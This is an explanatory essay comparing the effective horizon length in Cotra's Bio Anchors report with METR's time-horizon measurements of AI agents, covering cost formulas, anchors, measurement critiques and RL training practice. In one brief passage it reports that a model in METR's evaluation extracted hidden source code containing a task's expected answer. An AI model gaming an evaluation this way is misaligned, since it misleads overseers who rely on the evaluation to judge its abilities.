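# Effective horizon length in the Bio Anchors report, compared with later measurements of AI task length

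## What the 2020 report meant by effective horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, is a long draft report that tries to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI is AI that affects the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined this in terms of economic growth. The economy would grow about ten times as fast as it does now, doubling every two and a half years instead of around every 25. She released the report on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned in the post that its numbers were "very much in flux".

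The method has two steps, which the research group Epoch AI summarized visually in 2022. The first is to estimate how much computation it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a single model that would be transformative if many copies of it worked across the economy. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The second step is to estimate when a developer could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, rising budgets and algorithmic progress (reductions over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance). Cotra's median date was about 2050.

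Cotra used the human brain as a guide for the first step, which is the hard one. Since the 1990s, forecasters in the tradition of Ray Kurzweil had similarly expected human-level AI roughly when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that they had underestimated how much it takes to find the right program, even with a computer that could run a human mind. Training is the search for that program, and the amount of computation it requires depends on how much experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback.

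Cotra called that amount of experience the effective horizon length, and said it was her biggest source of uncertainty. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky includes it in what he calls "task type", and reports that technical reviewers thought task type was the most contentious part of the analysis.

The research organisation METR has since used "horizon" in a different sense, publishing "time horizons" for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model is likely to complete at a given rate, usually half the time. It describes a model that has already been trained, whereas Cotra's effective horizon length describes a training problem. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, traces the discussion of horizons back to Cotra's report but notes in a footnote that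 her definition differs from theirs.

### How long before a change shows its worth

Training a neural network involves making many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each adjustment requires evidence that it helps. Cotra defined effective horizon length as the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a chosen degree of confidence, whether a small change helped or hurt its performance.

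In her interview with Filan, Cotra explained the idea in terms of what counts as a data point. A language model gets a data point from each word it predicts, because the prediction can be scored at once. A model playing the strategy game StarCraft might play for ten minutes before the game is won or lost. A model working on a difficult college math problem might take an hour before anyone checks its answer against the back of the book. Evolution is the extreme case, since an animal lives for years and the only result is whether it reproduced.

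Several features of a problem make the horizon longer. The true measure of success may be available only rarely, and earlier substitute signals may be noisy or biased. An action may take a long time to have consequences, or its consequences may depend heavily on chance. Some very important inputs may be so rare that the model must process a lot of ordinary data before encountering one. Cotra expected horizons to be longer in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions, than in training a model to imitate or predict examples, though with wide variation within each.

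Noise and delay both appear in that list, and Filan asked whether the whole idea came down to noise. Cotra thought noise and delay were related but worth separating. Suppose a model sorts images and is told whether it was right for only a tenth of them. It needs many more images, but it can process them in parallel because no guess depends on the one before. Now suppose a model must walk to the kitchen, put on a pot of coffee, wait for it and pour a cup before it gets any feedback. The feedback has no noise, but the model has to go through the whole sequence to get it, unless the trainer finds a way to reward the steps along the way.

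If the aim is only to count computation, Filan objected, why separate them? Cotra's answer was about extrapolation. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones. She was not willing to assume that horizons would stay put, because they already seemed to be rising. The systems that learned Atari games in 2015 had settings that made them care about roughly the next seven seconds. By 2020 the equivalent figure for StarCraft and the team game Dota was five to ten minutes, by her account in the interview. (Her report gives about two minutes for OpenAI's Dota system.)

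### A long task can have a short horizon

A cautious estimate of the horizon for a customer service call would be the length of the call, which is several minutes. Cotra guessed that the effective horizon would be much shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, where feedback comes almost word by word, and because it can often work out the right reply from what the customer has just said. In Karnofsky's example, a model might get a million tries at writing the next sentence of a half-finished essay, and then write a whole essay by repeating that step, without ever training on whole essays.

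Most real problems mix skills with different horizons, which is why the definition has "on average" in it. Cotra's toy case is a simulated body with many complicated joints that earns a reward only for moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is difficult and takes most of the data, but the feedback is quick. Learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but the lesson is so simple that a few examples teach it. With N data points of the quick kind and M of the slow kind, the effective horizon is something like

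(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

If N is a million and M is ten, this comes to 1.1 steps.

The average is very sensitive to the mix, though. Another of Cotra's models covers skills with horizons from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2.

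### Subjective seconds

The units of effective horizon length have confused careful readers because the report defines it as an amount of data, measures it in seconds, and uses it as seconds per data point in the formula for training compute.

A subjective second is the amount of data a human would process in one second. People read at three or four words a second, so one subjective second for a language model is three or four words of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra converts to about 100 billion subjective seconds, or about 3,000 years of reading.

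That figure is GPT-3's total training data. GPT-3's horizon while it learned to predict text was about one token, or a third of a subjective second on the same conversion. Neither number measures wall-clock time. A fast enough computer could run a model through several subjective years in a few hours, and Cotra thought training with very long horizons would have to work that way because it would otherwise take far too long.

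### The cost formula

Cotra's estimate of training computation is a product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation, in FLOP, that the model performs per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, where P is its number of parameters. Multiplying the three gives a total in FLOP, because the subjective seconds and data points cancel.

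For F, Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). The reasoning is that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. She then multiplied the estimate by ten, reasoning that human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, which gave an F of about 1e16.

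The parameter count, P, is calculated from F. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model running at human speed would process one between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. Cotra chose to divide F by about 30, which gives roughly 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

The last two factors, K and α, describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. She gave both probability distributions, and in a worked example she set K to 1,700 and the exponent α to 0.8. With these values, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many data points, and a model with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

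The worked example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. Cotra assumed a one-hour horizon (H = 3,600), 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters, and arrived at 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. The printed calculation has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but the result matches 3e9.

Training compute is directly proportional to the horizon length, H, because the model has to keep running, at F operations per subjective second, until the feedback comes. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, a single data point with a one-year horizon takes about 3e23 FLOP. That is about three times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft system, which was the most computation-heavy training run of 2019. Under the formula, training requires hundreds of trillions of such data points.

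Increasing model size raises training cost more than increasing H by the same factor, because model size raises both F and P. A model ten times as large costs around 60 times as much to train. In the interview with Filan, Cotra accordingly ranked the brain's computing power as the most important input and horizon length second. But she had at least a rough central estimate for the brain's computing power, while for H she thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. That range covers about eight orders of magnitude, and training cost rises in proportion to H.

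### Three anchors that differ only in the horizon

Cotra dealt with this by dividing the possible horizons into three bands and treating each as a separate hypothesis. These hypotheses, called the short, medium and long horizon neural network anchors, share the same assumptions about F, P, K and α. Within each band she spread the probability evenly over factors of ten, so that a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 10 and 100 seconds. She weighted each hypothesis by her probability that it is roughly right.

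| Anchor | Effective horizon length, in subjective time | Median horizon | Median training FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | about 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds (12 days) | about 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long | 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 seconds (32 years) | about 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |

Cotra gave the medium band the most weight. Based on how evolution shaped human learning, she thought a transformative model might naively need horizons of months or longer. She also thought researchers could probably find ways to shorten these horizons by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. A further thousandfold cut, into the short band, seemed less likely to her.

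The other three anchors are the lifetime anchor (5%), based on the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32; the genome anchor (10%), which bases the parameter count on the number of bytes in the human genome; and the evolution anchor (10%), based on all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

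The report gives the lower end of the long band as "8.8 subjective hours", which must be an error. That figure is the median of the medium band, and Cotra says that each band spans a factor of 1,000. A band from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months, whereas a band that starts at 1,000,000 seconds has the one-year median that she reports. Epoch AI also lists the weights for the short, medium and long anchors as 15%, 30% and 20%, which swaps the short and long weights and makes Cotra look more confident in long horizons than she was.

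The median compute estimates are less precise than they look. Putting the central values into the formula with a 32-second horizon gives about 2e32 FLOP, about twenty times the median Cotra reports for the short anchor. For the long anchor, the same calculation gives 2e38, only twice her figure. She combined full probability distributions for the inputs, and the median of such a combination need not equal the product of the central values. Epoch AI's summary gives 1e32 for the short anchor and 1e37 for the long one, and a CeSIA textbook that draws on the summary repeats both figures. It seems safest to treat each median as accurate to within a factor of ten or so. That is small compared with the factor of ten million between the short and long anchors.

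## How METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents complete

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models, especially for what they could do without human supervision. It introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) have since revised and retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted a measure that could compare models as different as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the agents of 2025. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because strong models soon get nearly everything right, and a score on one test does not convert into a score on another. Human working time gives all the tasks a common unit. Kwa and colleagues credited this idea to an earlier proposal by Ngo and cited Cotra for a similar one.

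### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script. METR needed tasks that short to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 are mostly software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. In one 56-minute task, the solver writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the solver tries to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

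METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. The paper draws on more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt does not dominate. Researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no human time.

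Each model attempts each task about eight times, working through software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the logarithm of the task's length in human time, t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), one can solve it for the task length that goes with any success rate:

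p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, METR's August 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which the LessWrong user tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. So h is 137 minutes. For p = 0.8, the term (1/p − 1) is 0.25, and the published 80% figure implies a β of about 0.81, since 137 × 0.25^(1/0.81) is about 25 minutes. On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at an eight-hour task roughly a quarter of the time, and its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, though METR does not publish figures at that level. Nine months after the paper came out, one of its main authors, writing for METR, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

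METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, though it is often taken to mean how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human would. A model with a two-hour time horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up, but debugging a complex system is a long task because each fix exposes problems that only make sense in light of the earlier ones.

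A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, like a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times.

### What the measurements have found

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, across 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The horizon may already have been doubling faster among recent models. OpenAI's o3 was well above the trend line, and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Extending the long-run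 trend, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method and enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new suite, time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days on the old one.

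On 3 March, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on large values of β that made every curve a little too shallow. For a strong model, whose horizon is near the long end of the suite, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, which inflates the horizon estimate. According to a later METR note, removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

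By then the models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure. In May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The same month, METR (2026) found that its measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task.

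Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That growth is about twice as fast as the original long-run trend, but slightly slower than the 89-day doubling time METR had calculated in January.

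| Model | METR's reading published | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (released 2019) | March 2025 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Highest public models, new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

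The horizon grows nearly fifty-thousandfold from the first row to the last. The rows come from different versions of the suite, though, so small gaps between them mean little. The revised paper gives a horizon of 110 minutes for o3, while tdo quotes 92.

### How far to trust the numbers

Estimates of a model's time horizon are very imprecise because there are few long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the METR author who wrote about the measure's limits had "no idea" whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the task suite had become almost too easy to tell the strongest models apart, which widened the confidence interval to 5.3–66 hours. The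 human completion times for long tasks were also more likely to be guesses, which added noise.

METR replies that the slope of the trend is much more certain than any single model's horizon. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks of a certain length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the growth rate hardly changes. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Neither analysis rules out errors that grow with task length. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, notes that if METR consistently misjudged the long tasks that no human completed, it could also have misjudged the acceleration in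 2025.

The logistic curve handles occasional failures on trivially short tasks poorly. It gives them almost no probability, so the fit flattens to accommodate them and moves the 50% point toward longer tasks. The METR note on modelling choices tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Reasonable alternative curves gave Opus 4.6 horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5, well within METR's published error bars. The note concludes that the selection of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research problems.

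In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it harder to read METR's trend as steady progress, because some doublings required less improvement than others.

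Another complaint is that the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs are messier. METR agrees, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier half of these tasks, but improved at a similar rate on both halves. This is decent evidence about the trend within METR's suite, but months-long projects also require people to work together, and METR had no tasks that involved back-and-forth with a person. The METR author therefore saw no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean.

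Evidence from inside AI companies suggests the gap is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from models' scores on a separate capability index instead of using METR's direct measurements, so the exact ratios deserve less weight than the finding that the METR-style horizons were longer.

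Horizons differ by at least as much between domains. METR found horizons in math similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, in part because models perceive images poorly. The METR author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, concludes that the time a task takes people cannot fully account for how hard it is for AI, since models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve at a glance and quickly do other work that would take people an extremely long time. METR responds that it found similar exponential growth in other domains, starting from different levels. A time horizon should therefore be reported with the set of tasks it applies to, and the figures in the table are for software and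 closely related work.

### Where success is slow or hard to check

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues also tried to measure work that no program can score. They found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models still trailed experts on tasks that call for judgment, such as deciding what makes a good experiment, where feedback is unclear or late.

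Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In the first, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In the second, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The second is probably the test that METR (2026) had used in September on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated.

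The result of the design test is less clear than the headline suggests. Newsroom America writes that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The second statement is safer to rely on because it quotes METR's own ratings, which show models that are behind but improving. METR had seen a similar weakness in June, when Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize in an open-ended research task.

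These tests address Cotra's concern more directly than the main chart does, because slow and unclear feedback lengthens an effective horizon. But they measure finished models, so they cannot show how much training it would take to close the gap.

### Task length and training horizon

METR's figure and Cotra's can change independently, because METR's measures what a trained model can do and Cotra's measures how much experience a model needs for each training signal.

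A model's time horizon and the effective horizon of the problem it trained on can change independently. If a developer gives a finished model better tools and it begins to complete four-hour tasks instead of two-hour ones, its time horizon doubles but the effective horizon does not change. If the developer finds a way to reward a model for each correct step of a long task, instead of only for the final result, the effective horizon falls, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. The model's time horizon stays the same if training reaches the same end point as before.

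In an early forum exchange, one writer called "the horizon length of GPT-3" a type error. That is correct in Cotra's sense of the term, because she applies it to training problems and GPT-3 is a model. METR applies the term to models, and has measured GPT-3's horizon along with those of other models.

In a footnote, Cotra treats the length of the tasks a model can do as a clue to the effective horizon length of the problem it trained on. The tasks GPT-3 could do take a human less than a minute, and she found this consistent with its having trained on a problem with a short effective horizon. This inference depends on the assumption that a model learns long tasks by training on problems with long horizons.

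## Why the report expected long-horizon training, and how models learned long tasks

Cotra thought some useful models would not need long-horizon training. She expected that models trained on short-horizon problems could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of economically valuable human work, including customer service, research assistance and repetitive factory jobs. For code, she suggested in July 2020 that developers could reward a model when its program ran without errors or passed its tests, which is close to how AI companies now train coding agents. She expected long-horizon training mainly because she thought a transformative model would also need to learn new skills quickly.

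### The argument from meta-learning and evolution

Neural networks need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota system played 7,000 years of Dota, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra argued that a transformative model could not learn this slowly. To speed up economic growth tenfold, it would have to take over a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. Either way, it would have to learn things that its training data did not cover, about as efficiently as a person and without much human help.

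Cotra doubted that researchers could write an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person. The standard algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, makes the same kind of small adjustment after every data point, whereas a person can reason about what a particular experience implies. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient. She therefore expected them to use meta-learning, in which this slow algorithm trains a model on many learning tasks until the model develops its own, faster way to learn.

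Meta-learning lengthens the horizon because each data point is a whole episode of learning. If a small change makes a model slightly better at learning new games, nobody can tell from its next move. The model has to spend hours learning a game first. To guess how long the episodes would have to be for learning in general, Cotra looked at evolution. Natural selection seems to have shaped the architecture, motivation and development of animal brains for efficient learning over hundreds of millions of generations. Those generations lasted several months or years on average, so she took months or years as the "naive" default for the effective horizon. (She was not assuming that training would take as much computation as evolution did, which is the evolution anchor.)

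The weakest part of the argument is the inference from the length of a generation in evolution to the horizon length needed in training. Evolution could only score an animal by its offspring, but a developer can test how well a model learns at any interval. The record of meta-learning also gave the argument little support. Meta-learning had had little success by 2020, and Cotra suggested this was because models had been too small and horizons too short. That is plausible, but failures at small scale are poor evidence of what success would require.

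Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report, imagined two forms of long-horizon training. In one, copies of a model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years per episode. In the other, a model spends subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, proving a theorem or writing a novel before a person judges the result. AI companies have mostly used shortcuts instead of either approach.

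### The shortcuts and what became of them

Cotra listed several ways to avoid long horizons. Using them fully would take infrastructure and know-how, so she thought they were more likely to bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

Imitation and human feedback are one way for a model to learn long tasks without waiting for long-term results. The model can copy people who already know what works, or people can reward the steps they expect to help. Small children, for example, brush their teeth for their parents' approval, long before they see the benefit. AI companies were already relying on imitation in 2020. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of human writing. OpenAI scaled up pretraining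 by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

Cotra also suggested training a model to perform the short reasoning steps that people use when they think in words, and chaining those steps together. A model could then learn to imitate the output of the whole chain, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from its own search. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, write out long chains of short steps before they answer. But developers typically reward the chain based on whether the final answer is right, so feedback comes at the end of the chain rather than after each step.

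The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* give some idea of how much written reasoning helps. They give a model the plan and the knowledge it needs, so it only has to carry out the steps. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even two steps in a single turn. With it, models could complete much longer tasks. Ordinary models also became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not help, but reasoning models, which write out their steps, were unaffected.

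Small improvements in per-step reliability can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a model fails each step with probability P and cannot recover, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − P)^n, which falls to 50% at about 0.69/P steps. A model that fails one step in 50 therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps, and one that fails one step in 500 has the same chance at about 350 steps. *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?* (Sourbut, 2026) uses this formula to explain METR's trend. It proposes that time horizons grow exponentially because the share of subtasks that models cannot do shrinks exponentially, probably as the relevant training data grows. The formula is too simple, since Fithian found that half-hour tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute ones. Still, it shows how a model could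 double its time horizon without training on tasks twice as long.

Another hope was that skills learned on short tasks would generalize to longer ones. A model trained on sums of up to N digits might discover the rules of arithmetic and then manage longer sums. Software may be the closest real example. In February 2026 Cotra pointed to agents that had done precisely specified projects, such as writing a browser or a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a measured time horizon of about 12 hours would suggest. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. Easy checking probably matters so much because an agent can find and fix its mistakes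 as it goes, which turns a long project into a series of short ones.

Two of the shortcuts depend on the choice of task. Some tasks have naturally short cycles, such as a venture capitalist's decisions about individual companies. In others, the model acts only at the start, and a simulation that takes little compute can work out the consequences.

Finally, long-horizon skills might need few examples. Cotra's real-world example was OpenAI's Dota system, which had a horizon of about two minutes but beat people at a 20-minute game because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), Zhang, Meng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent takes up to 50 actions and learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. The model completed 2% of tasks before this training and 39% after 200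 training steps with a batch size of 16. That is very little experience compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but the model practiced only one kind of task and may not have improved at long tasks in general.

### Three ways the horizons could average out

Since training mixes short and long horizons, the formula for training compute needs an average horizon length. Cotra described three views of how long that average might be. On one view, the average stays short because most training is short-horizon. Predicting what comes next gives a model concepts that carry over to other skills with very little extra training.

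The opposite view is that long-horizon training dominates the average horizon length. On this view, some fraction p of the training data, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to go to long-horizon skills, especially learning complex new skills over months or years. The average horizon is then at least p times the long horizon. If the long horizon is one year, this minimum is nearly four days when p is 1% and more than five weeks when p is 10%.

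Exponential decay, the pattern behind the earlier example with the fraction q, lies between the two. Short skills help partly with longer ones, so each longer horizon needs less data than the one before. Cotra's averages of 15 minutes and 4.4 years follow if the horizons rise in tenfold steps and all the remaining data has the longest horizon. With q = 0.8, only about one data point in two million has the billion-second horizon, but those points contribute more than half of the average. With q = 0.2, 13% of the data points have the longest horizon.

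Cotra began her investigation leaning toward the view that long-horizon training dominates, and ended it very uncertain. Differing intuitions about this seemed to her an important reason people disagreed about timelines.

Recent practice seems to have moved toward long horizons. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from RL and other training after pretraining. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the digital agency Digital Applied, the software company Cursor used more computation on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base model. Episodes are also long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay puts them at more than 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models, and gives a guess of more than a million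 for training on tasks at the limit of o3's abilities. At GPT-3's three tokens per subjective second, 10,000 tokens take about an hour and a million take about four days, both within Cotra's medium band.

But her average is taken over data points, and long episodes supply very few of them. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on N tokens, each of which is a data point, and then trains it with RL on M episodes of L tokens. Averaged as in Cotra's toy example, the horizon in tokens is

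(N + M × L) / (N + M)

If pretraining and RL process the same number of tokens, the average horizon per data point is about two tokens, or less than one subjective second, because there are far fewer RL episodes than pretraining tokens. If RL processes nine times as many tokens as pretraining, the average is still about ten tokens, or three seconds. For a given number of RL tokens, the length of the episodes hardly affects the average, because longer episodes mean proportionally fewer data points. Noisy rewards hardly affect it either, because if it takes several episodes to judge a change to the model, the horizon rises and the number of data points falls by the same factor.

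By this measure, current practice best fits the view that short-horizon training dominates, even where RL takes half the computation or more. The calculation assumes that each token takes the same amount of computation in both phases. It also covers only existing models, and a transformative model might need a different mix of training.

### Transfer from short tasks, or practice at longer ones

One reading of this history is that short-horizon training transferred to long tasks. Until 2023, AI companies trained language models mainly to predict the next word, and time horizons grew anyway. GPT-4 succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a minute, though it had hardly any training on long tasks.

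The AI Futures Project puts more weight on lack of practice as the reason agents fail at long tasks. It guessed in 2025 that training was perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else, because short tasks take little compute and are easy to grade. When Anthropic's model Claude played Pokémon, it spent hours on levels that people finish in minutes, forgot where it was and got stuck in loops. People have a lifetime of practice at long tasks, brains that evolved to handle them, and an ability to learn from few examples. Developers cannot make up for this with volume, since a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours to play. On this view, horizons grow only as fast as developers can add longer tasks and make training more efficient.

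Zhang and colleagues found evidence that practice matters when they varied the maximum number of actions in a training episode. They call this limit the interaction horizon, which is different from both Cotra's horizon and METR's. The small model's best-of-eight score on AppWorld was about 17% with a limit of ten actions and about 60% with a limit of 30. Raising the limit to 60 brought no further gain. Very long episodes can do harm early in training because a weak agent wastes them, so earlier methods lengthened episodes on a fixed schedule. Elastic Horizon instead sets the limit slightly above the length of most of the agent's successful attempts, and adjusts it as those lengths change. With a model twice the size, this method reached 78% on AppWorld, compared with 66% for a fixed limit of 50. Episodes of 50 actions are short by METR's standards, though, so the results may not carry over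 to tasks that take days.

Progress across the industry also sped up when developers increased their use of RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, including METR's time horizon. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Developers had not targeted that setting with RL. If the gains had come from skills transferring automatically from short tasks, they would presumably have appeared on WeirdML too. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, and RL, written reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other.

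In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* why longer episodes had not slowed progress. Goedecke's reply, *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, includes a "pet theory" that fits both readings. He suspects that training on increasingly long records of agents at work made models less likely to give up. Persistence would be a simple lesson, like the direction of travel in Cotra's toy example, and a model that already had the component skills might learn it from a few long episodes.

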